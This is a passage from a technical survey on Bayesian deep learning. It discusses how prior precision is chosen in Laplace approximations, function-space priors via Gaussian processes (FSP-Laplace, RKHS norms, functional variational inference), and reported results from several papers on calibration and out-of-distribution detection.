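In the three-weight model, the data add no curvature for w₂ and weight decay has pulled it to zero, so its contribution to the formula is −½ log τ + ½ log τ − 0, which is zero for every τ. The intercept and slope alone therefore determine the chosen τ. If both have fitted values of 1, the marginal likelihood is highest at τ ≈ 0.9 and the variance at x = 3 is about 2.2. If both are 10, the best τ is about 0.01 and the variance is 101. The size of the slope is linked to how sharply the function may bend beyond x = 2 only because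 all three weights have the same prior.

### When the same function gets a different uncertainty

A further problem with the marginal likelihood is that, in ReLU networks, it can differ between weights that produce the same function. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) uses the example c × max(0, ax), which is the same function for a = c = 1 as for a = 10, c = 0.1. For positive x the Jacobian is (cx, ax), so the prior variance under the implied kernel is (a² + c²)x²/τ. That is 2x²/τ for the first pair of weights and about 100x²/τ for the second. The marginal likelihood and the τ that maximizes it also differ between the two pairs.

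Normalization layers cause a related difficulty because they rescale their inputs to a standard size. Multiplying all the weights that feed into such a layer by ten leaves the function unchanged, but it multiplies the weights' squared norm by a hundred and divides the corresponding Jacobian entries by ten. According to Pal and Rai, Javier Antorán and colleagues showed in 2022 that this undermines the interpretation of the marginal likelihood as a comparison of prior and posterior volumes. Antorán and colleagues proposed a different weight prior that accounts for the unequal sizes of the Jacobian entries.

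For plain ReLU networks, Pal and Rai rescale every hidden unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights have a fixed balance before fitting the Laplace approximation. Weight settings that differ only by such rescaling then lead to the same τ and the same uncertainty. Several balances are possible, and they use the marginal likelihood to choose one.

To test this, they randomly rescaled a network trained on FashionMNIST to make 20 versions with the same outputs. The standard procedure gave values of τ that differed by a factor of up to 4.1. For the same image, the predicted probability of a class differed by up to 0.26 between versions. With prior rebalancing, these differences disappeared apart from rounding errors.

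Random rescaling is a harsh test, though, because ordinary training seems to produce a fairly consistent balance. The standard deviation of log τ was only 0.016 across 20 separate training runs, compared with 0.356 across the rescaled versions. The balance from ordinary training can still be poor. On a CIFAR-10 convolutional network that Pal and Rai had not artificially rescaled, standard Laplace with KFAC had an average confidence of 53% at an accuracy of 77%. Rebalancing raised the confidence to 64%, reduced ECE from 0.248 to 0.130 and improved the negative log-likelihood from 0.877 to 0.734, with almost no change in accuracy. On three larger networks with normalization layers, they could rebalance only for the last-layer approximation, and the predictions of the original networks did not improve. They did not test OOD detection.

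### Estimating the prior before fine-tuning

Kuśmierczyk, da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, estimate τ before they train anything. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to fine-tune a large pretrained model. It keeps each selected weight matrix fixed and adds to it a product of two thin matrices, U and V, multiplied by a constant α/r. The rank r is the number of columns of U. Only the entries of U and V change in training, and each has a Gaussian prior with precision τ. Every entry of the added matrix then has the prior variance

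θ = α² / (rτ²)

Their method uses the fact that all training examples share one update. If θ is large, the update will probably change the model's outputs considerably, and in similar ways for examples with similar gradients. For each example n, they compute the residual eₙ, which is the label minus the pretrained model's prediction, and the gradient gₙ of that prediction with respect to the added matrix. For two different examples, the product of the residuals should on average be

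eₙeₘ ≈ θ gₙ · gₘ

The right-hand side is the implied kernel with θ in place of 1/τ. We estimate θ by least squares over all pairs of different examples, then set τ = 1/θ. Pairing an example with itself would inflate the estimate of θ because of the noise in its label. The calculation took at most 40 seconds, while fine-tuning took 30 to 40 minutes.

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues tested the method on RoBERTa-large, a language model, using three datasets of positive and negative reviews and one of news articles in four categories. They fine-tuned with 64 to 4,096 examples, reserving a fifth of them for validation. Their τ gave a lower negative log-likelihood than the MAP network in all 46 runs, and a lower one than the marginal likelihood did in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples. Validation search lowered it further, by 0.03 to 0.09 on average.

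They also tested OOD detection, with movie reviews as the OOD inputs for the news task and news articles for the review tasks. Their score was the mutual information between prediction and weights: the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual sampled predictions. It is high when the sampled predictions disagree, so it aims at the epistemic part of the uncertainty. For the news task the results were:

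| Method for choosing τ | Negative log-likelihood, 64 examples | AUROC, 64 examples | Negative log-likelihood, 4,096 examples | AUROC, 4,096 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood | 1.336 | 0.360 | 0.354 | 0.946 |
| Prior predictive matching | 0.458 | 0.861 | 0.277 | 0.904 |
| Validation search | 0.439 | 0.885 | 0.258 | 0.922 |

The methods share the same trained network and differ only in τ, but with 64 examples their AUROC ranges from worse than chance to 0.885. Selecting τ by marginal likelihood gave such a wide prior that accuracy fell from 86% to 40%. With 4,096 examples, this approach had the best AUROC and the worst log-likelihood, so the τ that suits ordinary test inputs isn't necessarily the one that best separates them from OOD inputs. On the review tasks, the new method's average AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.81. It beat marginal likelihood in all 34 runs and validation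 search in 30.

The marginal likelihood fails partly because these networks were trained without weight decay, so w* was not the MAP estimate that the formula assumes. When Kuśmierczyk and colleagues used their own estimate of τ as weight decay during fine-tuning, selecting τ by marginal likelihood gave nearly the same value and performed about as well as their method.

The experiments also show a mismatch between the prior and the linearized network. According to the formula for θ, τ should fall with the square root of the rank, but the best τ on validation data fell roughly in proportion to the rank. Under the prior, U and V are both random around zero, so the variance of their product is proportional to 1/τ². After linearization around the trained U and V, the variance is proportional to 1/τ. A prior that describes the original network well can therefore have the wrong scale for the linearized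 one. On the news task, the method's negative log-likelihood rose from 0.367 at rank 4 to 0.486 at rank 64, while the best possible τ gave about 0.30 at both ranks.

### Confidence far from the data

A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region it never leaves. There the logits grow linearly with the multiplier, so the probability of one class approaches 1. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that this happens for almost every input, however little it resembles the training data.

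Kristiadi and colleagues showed that a Gaussian distribution over the weights limits this confidence in two-class problems. Far from the data, the standard deviation of the logit also grows in proportion to the distance, so the ratio in the probit approximation approaches a constant. Suppose the mean logit at distance x is 2x and its standard deviation is sx. The predicted probability then approaches

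logistic(2 / (s√(π/8)))

This is 0.96 for s = 1, 0.74 for s = 3 and 0.58 for s = 10. If the variance comes entirely from the prior, going from s = 1 to s = 10 means lowering τ by a factor of 100. So the confidence stays below 1 by an amount that depends on τ.

They proved that a Gaussian on the last layer alone is enough. If μ is the vector of trained last-layer weights and v is the smallest variance that the Gaussian has in any direction, the limit is at most

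logistic(‖μ‖ / √(πv/8))

The bound can be very loose. If the norm of μ is 2 and the data determine one direction of the last-layer weights to within a standard deviation of 0.1, then v = 0.01 and the bound is logistic(32), which is effectively 1.

In the experiments, they chose τ with the noise images described above and then tested on noise images multiplied by a large factor, which makes the noise test easier than it looks. For two classes of CIFAR-10 and a factor of 100, last-layer Laplace reduced the average confidence on noise from 98.9% to 50.6%. It also reduced confidence on ordinary test images from 96.3% to 76.4%. With all ten classes and a factor of 2,000, AUROC was:

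| Training data | OOD inputs | MAP network | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace with KFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographed house numbers | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 0.109 | 1.000 | 0.876 |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.986 |
| Handwritten digits | Scaled noise | 0.001 | 0.096 | 0.973 |

The gains are small on real images, and one result is worse than the MAP network's. They are large on scaled noise, except that last-layer Laplace failed on the network trained on digits, with an average confidence of 99.9% on noise. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it applies only to two-class problems.

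*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, a second paper by Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), addresses the remaining overconfidence. Far from the data, a model should assign equal probabilities to all classes, but with a finite number of ReLU features the variance grows only with the square of the distance. In the three-weight model, the feature max(0, x − 2) starts to contribute variance at x = 2. Adding infinitely many such features, suitably scaled and starting at every point further out, gives a GP prior whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then grows faster than the logit, so the probabilities approach equality.

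Kristiadi and colleagues add this GP's variance to that of an already trained network. The GP has almost no variance near the data, so ordinary predictions hardly change and the data barely update it. It therefore also adds little uncertainty in gaps between readings, such as the one in the river log. It guarantees high uncertainty far from the data, but doesn't let the user specify how smooth the function is between nearby points.

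### Deep networks and priors fitted to a GP

A more general objection to independent Gaussian priors is that the same prior implies different functions in different architectures. In *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020) drew random weights with variance 1 for tanh networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers and plotted the resulting functions. With more layers, the functions looked more like horizontal lines. One reason is that tanh never increases the difference between two numbers, while each layer adds the same random biases for every input. Differences between inputs therefore shrink with each layer relative to what all inputs have in common.

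Convolutional networks have a similar problem. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Tran and colleagues found that each random draw of the weights put nearly all images into a single class, although the average prediction over 200 draws was close to uniform across classes. Someone who adopts this prior therefore assumes that nearly all images probably belong to one class, without knowing which.

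Their remedy keeps a prior on the weights but adjusts it until random networks resemble draws from a chosen GP. The procedure repeats these steps:

1. Pick a set of inputs, such as 100 points of which 70 come from the training data and 30 from random locations.
2. Draw functions from the GP and from the network's current prior, and evaluate both at these inputs.
3. Train a second network to give high outputs for the GP's functions and low outputs for the others, with a limit on how steeply its output can change. The difference between its average outputs estimates the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance by which one would have to move the samples of one distribution to turn them into the other.
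4. Change the variances of the weight prior slightly to reduce this distance.

In the simplest version, each layer has one variance for its weights and another for its offsets. A hierarchical version also treats these variances as random. After fitting the prior, Tran and colleagues sampled from the posterior with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. On a one-dimensional regression problem with a gap in the data, the ordinary priors led to overconfident predictions in the gap, while the fitted priors preserved the GP's length scale and amplitude. On CIFAR-10, the percentages of correctly classified test images were as follows for three convolutional networks:

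| Method | LeNet5 | PreResNet20 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Gaussian prior | 74.65 | 85.34 | 81.47 |
| Fixed Gaussian prior, artificially sharpened posterior | 74.08 | 87.70 | 82.25 |
| Gaussian prior fitted to a GP | 75.15 | 86.86 | 83.34 |
| Hierarchical prior, not fitted | 75.22 | 87.26 | 86.03 |
| Hierarchical prior fitted to a GP | 76.51 | 88.20 | 87.03 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 71.13 | 87.77 | 81.96 |

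Fitting improved both kinds of prior on every network, by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points. On VGG16, however, switching from a fixed to a hierarchical prior without fitting gained 4.6 points, so a large part of the improvement there did not come from the GP. Tran and colleagues also concede that choosing a GP as the target is essentially heuristic, since no theory shows that such priors are better.

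These results don't carry over directly to standard Laplace. The flat lines are functions that the original network computes with random weights, while the implied kernel uses the Jacobian at the trained weights, where the network is usually far from flat. A fitted prior wouldn't keep its meaning after linearization either. If weight i has the fitted variance vᵢ and Jᵢ(x) is its entry in the Jacobian, the implied kernel is

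k(x, x′) = Σᵢ vᵢ Jᵢ(x) Jᵢ(x′)

This still depends on the trained network's Jacobian and need not resemble the GP kernel to which Tran and colleagues fitted the variances.

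## Training a network under a Gaussian process prior

Cinquin and colleagues drop the prior on weights and instead penalize the function the network computes. The user chooses a Gaussian process (GP) that describes plausible functions, then trains the network to find the most probable function it can represent, given the data and the GP. The weight-space equivalent is ordinary training with weight decay. In function space, "most probable" needs a new definition because distributions over functions have no probability density in the usual sense.

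### A most probable function without a density

A density is probability per unit of volume. Volume is well defined for a finite number of weights, but not for functions, because a space of functions has infinitely many dimensions. In such a space, a ball of radius 1 contains infinitely many non-overlapping balls of radius 1/4. If these small balls all have the same positive volume, the large ball has infinite volume. Otherwise, the small balls have zero volume. In both cases, the volume can't be used to define a density.

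Ratios avoid the problem. For a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1, take the probability of landing within a distance r of 0 and divide it by the probability of landing within r of 1. As r shrinks, the result approaches e^½ ≈ 1.65. This equals the ratio of the densities at 0 and 1, but the calculation doesn't need a density, so it also works for functions. A function f* is a weak mode of a distribution P if every ball around f* has positive probability and

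lim sup (r → 0) of P(ball of radius r around f) / P(ball of radius r around f*) ≤ 1 for every function f

In other words, no other function has a higher probability in its immediate neighborhood. Cinquin and colleagues take this definition of a weak mode from Lambley's *Strong maximum a posteriori estimation in Banach spaces with Gaussian priors* (2023). For a strong mode, the ball of radius r around the function has to match the highest probability of any ball of that radius, even if a different ball is best at each r. *Classification of small-ball modes and maximum a posteriori estimators in metric spaces* (2023) distinguishes ten meaningful definitions of this kind and gives conditions under which they all agree. Lambley proved that weak and strong modes coincide under mild conditions for posteriors with a Gaussian prior, so the choice between them makes no difference here.

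For a GP with mean function μ, the ratio has a simple limit:

P(ball around f) / P(ball around μ) → exp(−½ ‖f − μ‖²)

Here ‖f − μ‖ is the RKHS norm, named after the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions for which it is finite. It measures how implausible a deviation from the mean is under the GP's kernel. A weighted sum of kernel functions, Σᵢ bᵢ k(·, zᵢ), has the squared norm Σᵢⱼ bᵢbⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ), and the RKHS consists of such sums and their limits. For some kernels there is a more intuitive formula. Under the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, amplitude a and length scale ℓ, the squared norm of a function on the real line is

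(1/2a²) × (∫ f(x)² dx / ℓ + ℓ ∫ f′(x)² dx)

The norm is large if the function's values are far from zero relative to a, or if the function is steep over a wide range.

For a function outside the RKHS, the ratio of ball probabilities goes to zero. When the RKHS is infinite-dimensional, random draws from the GP almost never lie in it. For instance, draws from the Matérn GP with ν = 1/2 have no derivative anywhere, while the formula above requires one. The most probable function is therefore much smoother than a typical draw. Similarly, the most probable point of a Gaussian in many dimensions is its center, but almost all draws land far from it.

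### The training objective

The posterior reweights the prior by the likelihood of the data. This multiplies each ratio of ball probabilities by a ratio of likelihoods, so the most probable function minimizes

R(f) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | f(xᵢ)) + ½ ‖f − μ‖²

FSP-Laplace minimizes R over the functions f(·, w) that the network can represent. The first term of R is the usual training loss, and the second replaces the weight-decay term (τ/2)‖w‖².

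Unlike weight decay, the new penalty depends only on the function the network computes, so rescaling a ReLU network's weights without changing its outputs does not change the penalty.

For regression with Gaussian noise, the minimizer of R over all functions is the GP's posterior mean. If training minimized R exactly, a network flexible enough to represent that mean would therefore just reproduce GP regression. Cinquin and colleagues want to combine the GP prior with the implicit biases that help deep networks generalize. With this objective, those biases can affect the prediction only because the network can't represent every function and training is inexact.

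### From all functions to network functions

Lambley's theorem says that the minimizers of R over the whole RKHS are the weak modes of the posterior. It doesn't cover a search restricted to network functions, so Cinquin and colleagues approach the restriction gradually:

1. They assume that functions drawn from the GP are continuous on a bounded input region. The likelihood must also vary continuously with the function and must not grow too quickly for large function values, which is true for Gaussian noise. Finally, some network functions must have a finite RKHS norm, and the set of these functions must be closed. Cinquin and colleagues support the last condition by pointing out that computers store weights as numbers of limited size.
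2. They relax the restriction. Any function f is allowed, but the objective has the extra term d(f)²/(2λ²), where d(f) is the distance from f to the nearest network function. This amounts to a fictitious measurement of d(f) that gave the result zero, with a Gaussian error of standard deviation λ.
3. Their Proposition 1 states that, for every positive λ, the relaxed posterior has at least one weak mode, and that its weak modes are exactly the minimizers of the relaxed objective. Lambley's theorem applies because the extra term is continuous and never negative.
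4. Their Proposition 2 lets λ go to zero. Every sequence of the corresponding minimizers then has a subsequence that converges to a network function with finite norm. This function minimizes R among all such network functions.
5. Under further technical assumptions, the relaxed posteriors converge to the posterior restricted to network functions.
6. Cinquin and colleagues conjecture that the limiting function is a weak mode of this restricted posterior, and leave the proof to future work.

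The last step doesn't follow from the others, because the modes of a sequence of distributions can converge to a point that isn't a mode of the limiting distribution. For example, a mixture can give weight 1 − λ to a Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and weight λ to a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation λ². The narrow peak has a height of about 0.4/λ, so the mode is at 0 for every small λ. But as λ goes to zero, the mixture converges to the first Gaussian, whose mode is at 3.

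The network can be trained despite the gap, which concerns only how to interpret the result. A network that minimizes R is a good compromise between fit and plausibility under the GP even if the conjecture is false. Training would also probably stop at a local minimum, which neither proposition covers. A separate problem is that exp(−R) often has an infinite integral, because the weights can change without changing the function, so R often can't be treated as a negative log density over the weights. Cinquin and colleagues avoid this problem by linearizing the network after training, before they compute the covariance.

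### Estimating the norm at context points

The RKHS norm of a network generally has no closed formula. Cinquin and colleagues estimate it from the network's values at a finite set of inputs C, the context points:

‖f − μ‖² ≈ (f(C) − μ(C))ᵀ K_C⁻¹ (f(C) − μ(C))

where K_C is the matrix of kernel values between context points. Half of this estimate is, apart from a constant, the negative log density that the GP gives to the function values at C, where an ordinary density does exist.

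Suppose there are two context points, the prior mean is zero, the prior variance is 1, and the correlation is 0.9. For the function values u and v, the penalty is

½ (u² + v² − 1.8uv) / 0.19

The penalty is ½ × 3.8/0.19 = 10 for the values (1, −1) and ½ × 0.2/0.19 ≈ 0.53 for the values (1, 1). The second pair therefore has about 13,000 times the density of the first under the GP. The difference between the two function values has a prior variance of 0.2, so a difference of 2 is about 4.5 standard deviations.

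The penalty depends strongly on how close the context points are. For an RBF kernel:

| Distance between the points (length scales) | Correlation | Cost of (1, −1) | Cost of (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.46 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.53 |
| 0.14 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.50 |

If the context points are many length scales apart, the penalty only pulls each value toward the prior mean and doesn't encourage smoothness. The points therefore have to be fairly dense compared with the length scale, which is easy with one input variable but hard with hundreds, because random points are then rarely close to each other.

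The data can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the readings at the two points with correlation 0.9 are 1 and −1. If the network can take any values there, its optimal outputs are (s, −s), with s = 1/(1 + 10σ²). When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, s is 0.91, so the function stays close to the readings. When the standard deviation is 1, s is 0.09, so noise accounts for almost all of the difference between the readings in the optimal fit.

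The estimate never exceeds the true squared norm. It is the squared norm of the least costly function that passes through the network's values at C (measured relative to μ). The network itself passes through those values too, so its norm can't be lower. Any wiggle between the context points goes unpenalized. To limit this problem without using many context points at once, Cinquin and colleagues draw new ones at every training step. Each step of the training loop works as follows:

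1. Draw a batch of b examples from the n training examples, and compute their negative log-likelihood. Multiply it by n/b so that it stands for the whole dataset. Without this factor the prior would count too heavily.
2. Draw a new set of context points at random.
3. Evaluate the network at the context points, and compute half the estimated squared norm.
4. Add the two terms and change the weights slightly to reduce the sum.

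Each step also requires evaluating the network once at each context point and solving a linear system with K_C. If there are as many context points as examples in the batch, the number of network evaluations doubles.

The user also has to choose where to draw the context points from, and they should cover all inputs at which someone might later use the network. For tabular data, Cinquin and colleagues drew them uniformly from a box that extends each variable's observed range by half its width on either side. For images, they tried random pixel values and pictures from another dataset, and this choice had a large effect on OOD scores. In one-dimensional tests on noisy readings of a sine curve, a periodic kernel produced periodic functions within the region the context points covered. Rough priors needed more context points than smooth ones.

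In most experiments, Cinquin and colleagues chose the kernel's parameters, including its length scale, by maximizing the marginal likelihood of a Gaussian process (GP). For classification, they first converted the labels into approximate regression targets, because a GP's marginal likelihood can't be computed exactly with class labels.

### When the true norm is infinite

To simplify the derivation, Cinquin and colleagues assume that every function the network can represent has a finite RKHS norm. Whether this is true depends on the kernel and the network's nonlinearity. For a Matérn kernel with d input variables, a function needs about ν + d/2 square-integrable derivatives to have a finite norm. A tanh network has derivatives of every order, so its norm is finite on any bounded region. A ReLU network has kinks, which keep the norm finite when ν = 1/2 and there is one input variable, but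 make it infinite when there are two or more input variables or ν = 3/2.

The RBF kernel is stricter still. Functions in its RKHS have derivatives of every order, so they can't have kinks, and the only straight line among them is the zero function. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so with a prior mean of zero, the zero function is the only one it can represent with a finite RKHS norm. The assumptions behind the two propositions can still hold, but the exact minimizer of R would be the zero function, whatever the data.

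Training works anyway because it uses the estimate. The function max(0, x) shows what happens. Place three context points at −h, 0 and h, and set the amplitude and length scale to 1. The penalties are:

| Spacing h | max(0, x), RBF kernel | Straight line x, RBF kernel | max(0, x), Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 25.4 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
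| 0.01 | 2,500 | 0.50 | 0.003 |

Under the RBF kernel, the penalty on the kink grows without limit as the context points approach it, but under the Matérn kernel it stays bounded. (The straight line's RBF penalty would also grow without limit if context points filled a whole interval, but far more slowly.) So a ReLU network with an RBF prior has a finite penalty whose size depends on how close the context points are to its kinks. The points change at every step, so the penalty does too, and a few unlucky draws can dominate it. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of K_C, a common numerical safeguard, caps the penalty, but then the constant partly determines how strong the prior is.

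*Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence* (Cinquin and Bamler, 2024) reports a related problem with a different training method that also uses GP priors. Small ReLU networks tended to underfit under a smooth prior, such as one with an RBF kernel, which is what a heavy penalty on kinks would cause. Under a rough Matérn prior, their uncertainty tended to collapse instead. Tanh networks worked with most standard kernels and could be smaller.

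A tanh network also has an infinite norm under the RBF kernel, because functions in that RKHS extend to complex inputs without a singularity, while tanh has one at iπ/2. The penalty for this mismatch rises much more slowly than the penalty for a kink, and the experiments suggest that it does little harm. Cinquin and colleagues used tanh networks for their regression experiments and chose the nonlinearity for image classification by hyperparameter search.

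### Why functional variational inference runs into an infinite divergence

Shengyang Sun and colleagues had already trained Bayesian networks under GP priors in 2019. Their method, functional variational inference (FVI), adjusts a distribution Q over network functions to maximize

average log-likelihood under Q − KL(Q, P)

where P is the GP prior. The Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence is the average, over functions drawn from Q, of the logarithm of how much more probable the function is under Q than under P. It is infinite if Q gives positive probability to a set of functions that has probability zero under P.

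Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*, proved that this happens for practically every combination of a network and a useful GP. Their proof covers networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid nonlinearities and any GP that isn't limited to a finite number of basis functions, such as those with RBF or Matérn kernels. A network with a finite number of weights can represent only a small subset of all functions, and the GP assigns that subset probability zero.

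Two inputs are enough to see the effect. Take a model with a single weight w whose output is w everywhere, and let w have mean 0 and variance 1. At two inputs, its values always lie on the line u = v. A GP with correlation 0.9 between the inputs spreads its probability over the whole plane, so the line has probability zero and the KL divergence is infinite. Adding independent noise with variance ε to the model's two values makes it finite:

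| Added variance ε | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.70 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 |
| 10⁻¹² | 12.2 |

The result depends on ε, which is not part of the model or the prior. The divergence can stay finite on larger sets of inputs when the network has more weights. For a network with a million weights, it may well be finite on a few hundred inputs, although it is infinite over all inputs.

Sun and colleagues showed that the KL divergence over functions is the supremum of the divergences at all finite sets of inputs. FVI replaces this supremum with an average over random sets and adds noise for stability. The distribution of a nonlinear network's outputs has no closed form, so FVI must also estimate the gradient of the divergence from samples. According to Cinquin and Bamler, this makes the method difficult to use in practice.

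Burt and colleagues tested these approximations on Bayesian linear regression, where the prior and Q use the same finite set of features, so the true divergence is finite and the exact posterior is known. On a dataset of 40 readings generated from 20 features, all the approximations overfitted to some extent. Drawing new inputs at every step came closer to the exact posterior than keeping one fixed set, and estimating gradients from samples generally made the result worse. They left out a rescaling of the KL term that Sun and colleagues had introduced to counter overfitting. Overfitting is expected because an average over finite sets can't exceed the supremum, so it gives the prior too little weight. The norm estimate in FSP-Laplace also gives the prior too little weight, for the same reason.

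Training in FSP-Laplace needs only the norm of a single function, not a divergence between distributions. This norm can be finite even if the set of all network functions has probability zero under the GP, so the method avoids the problem that Burt and colleagues identified. The spread around the function comes from the later Laplace step. However, the norm is still infinite whenever the trained function lies outside the RKHS, as with a ReLU network and an RBF kernel.

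Researchers who kept the variational approach have avoided the infinite divergence in other ways. Tim Rudner and colleagues, in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), define both the prior and Q through distributions over the weights of the same network. The divergence over functions then cannot exceed the divergence over weights, which is normally finite. The networks have to match, since Burt and colleagues showed that the divergence is infinite for two ReLU networks with one hidden layer of different widths. This method also gives up the main attraction of a function-space prior, because the user must again express beliefs about functions through weights.

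Cinquin and Bamler keep the GP prior and change the divergence. They linearize the network, so that Q is also a GP, and add a small constant to the diagonal of both covariance matrices. The resulting regularized KL divergence is finite for any pair of GPs. The constant resembles the noise in FVI, but it is part of the divergence's definition. The estimate also has a known error bound, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs. A larger constant weakens the influence of the prior, so they recommend the smallest value that avoids numerical errors and use 10⁻¹⁰.

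Cinquin and Bamler compared their method with Rudner and colleagues' on a task with strong prior knowledge, estimating ocean currents from 20 velocity measurements. A GP prior based on the physics of fluids gave an expected log-likelihood of −6.6, compared with −22.7 for the weight-based prior. An exact GP with the same physical knowledge reached −0.5, so using a network hurt performance on this small dataset. On 11 tabular regression datasets without such prior knowledge, Cinquin and Bamler's method still had the best average rank for log-likelihood (1.5, against 2.0 for FVI, 2.5 for standard Laplace and 2.7 for Rudner and colleagues' method).

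Other work changes the network so that a weight prior behaves like a GP. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* adjusts the variances of the weights. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) also learns the activation function, and reports that a wide network with a single hidden layer can then closely match the desired functions.

### The price of training under the prior

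Standard Laplace can add uncertainty estimates to an already trained network, and in regression it leaves the predictions unchanged. FSP-Laplace requires training the network with the RKHS penalty, so its predictions differ from those of a network trained with weight decay. The Laplace step does not change the new mean prediction, but that is of little use to someone who wanted error bars for an existing model. Trying another kernel also requires retraining, while users of standard Laplace can change τ in seconds.

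Training under a GP prior may make a network's predictions better or worse. On a two-dimensional classification task with two crescent-shaped classes, away from the data, FSP-Laplace's mean returned to the prior mean of zero, while the weight-decay network's predictions stayed confident. Weber and colleagues, whose software library includes FSP-Laplace, count the improved MAP estimate among the method's benefits when prior knowledge is available. On FashionMNIST, Cinquin and colleagues measured an accuracy of 90.9% with the GP prior and 90.0% with weight decay. On 11 tabular datasets, however, the weight-decay network had a better average rank for log-likelihood than FSP-Laplace (1.36 against 1.64). Part of that difference may come from the uncertainty FSP-Laplace adds rather than from its mean predictions.

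The covariance calculation can also be applied to a network trained with weight decay, but the result would combine the mean from one prior with the variance from another. In the river example, an RBF kernel with a length scale of four hours gave a standard deviation of 0.19 degrees at hour 5. This is the uncertainty around the GP's own prediction. If the weight-decay network's prediction is 1 degree away from the GP's, an error bar of 0.19 degrees around the network's prediction is far too narrow.

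A consistent correction for the linearized network is to center the Gaussian at w* − Λ⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of R at the trained weights w* and Λ is the precision matrix under the GP prior. This avoids retraining but changes the predictions, and it is reliable only if the shift is small enough for the linearization to remain accurate.

As of December 2026, no published method appears to compute a Laplace approximation under a freely chosen GP prior for an already trained network while keeping the network's predictions. One of the closest alternatives, the infinite-feature extension by Kristiadi and colleagues, adds the variance of a particular GP to a trained ReLU network, but the user can't choose the kernel freely.

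In *Fixed-Mean Gaussian Processes for Post-hoc Bayesian Deep Learning*, Ortega, Rodriguez-Santana and Hernández-Lobato (2024) allow more choice of kernel. They construct a GP whose posterior mean equals the trained network's output and use variational inference to fit only its variance. The kernel must be universal, meaning its functions can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. The RBF kernel is universal, but a periodic kernel is not because it can produce only periodic functions. The method needs the network's outputs but not its Jacobian, so it also works for models whose weights are inaccessible.

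When the mean is fixed, the prediction errors on the training data can no longer change, and the usual variational objective improves as the variance at each training point shrinks. If the kernel's parameters are free, the variance can therefore shrink to zero. Ortega and colleagues replace the average log-likelihood with the logarithm of the average likelihood, which favors a larger variance where the network's errors are large. They present the ability to model input-dependent noise as an advantage, but it is a drawback for estimating epistemic uncertainty, because some of the fitted variance then describes noise that more data would not remove. The kernel's parameters are also fitted to the network's errors, so they don't necessarily express what the user believed about the function beforehand.

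*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) instead places GPs inside a frozen network. It replaces the activation function in a layer with a GP whose mean is the original function, so the mean activations don't change. The GP's variance grows as the layer's inputs move away from stored values. Because the prior describes individual neurons, a user can't directly specify that the network's output should be periodic or have a certain length scale.

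## Computing the uncertainty under a Gaussian process prior

Training under the GP penalty produces a single network, without measuring how much the predictions of other plausible networks would differ from its own. FSP-Laplace gets this measure as standard Laplace does, from the curvature of the training objective at the trained weights w*. The data contribute the same GGN as before. The prior contributes a matrix that combines the kernel with the network's Jacobian, which replaces τ times the identity matrix.

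### From a kernel to a Gaussian on the weights

Let C be the set of context points, K the matrix of kernel values between them, and J(C) the matrix that stacks the Jacobians J(x) of all context points. Replacing the network in the training penalty with its linearization gives

½ rᵀ K⁻¹ r, where r = f(C, w*) + J(C)(w − w*) − μ(C)

This expression is quadratic in w, so it is the negative log density of a Gaussian over the weights, apart from a constant. The precision of that Gaussian is J(C)ᵀ K⁻¹ J(C), and its mean is a set of weights for which the linearized network comes as close as possible to the prior mean μ. Adding the GGN gives the posterior precision:

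Λ = J(C)ᵀ K⁻¹ J(C) + G

The posterior is centered at w* because training minimized the sum of the penalty and the data term.

The linearized network's outputs at C have exactly the prior covariance K if the rows of J(C) are linearly independent, which requires at least as many weights as context points. The prior at these points therefore has the kernel's amplitude, length scale and period. Under standard Laplace, the prior covariance of the same outputs would be J(C)J(C)ᵀ/τ.

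At other inputs, the result also depends on which functions the linearized network can represent. The network can only add combinations of its Jacobian features, one per weight, to the trained function. Cinquin and colleagues show that, with the exact RKHS norm, the Gaussian on the weights corresponds to a projection of the GP onto these features. Every direction in function space outside their span gets zero variance. If the GP prior allows a sharp bend that no combination of features can produce, the posterior excludes it.

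### The three-weight model under a GP prior

The model w₀ + w₁x + w₂ max(0, x − 2), with readings at x = −1, 0 and 1, shows the difference from a weight prior. Place context points at −3, 0 and 3 and let K be the identity matrix, so that the function values at these points are independent and each has a prior variance of 1. The rows of J(C) are (1, −3, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 3, 1). The GGN has 12, 8 and 0 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives these precision matrices:

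| | Row for w₀ | Row for w₁ | Row for w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior precision | 3, 0, 1 | 0, 18, 3 | 1, 3, 1 |
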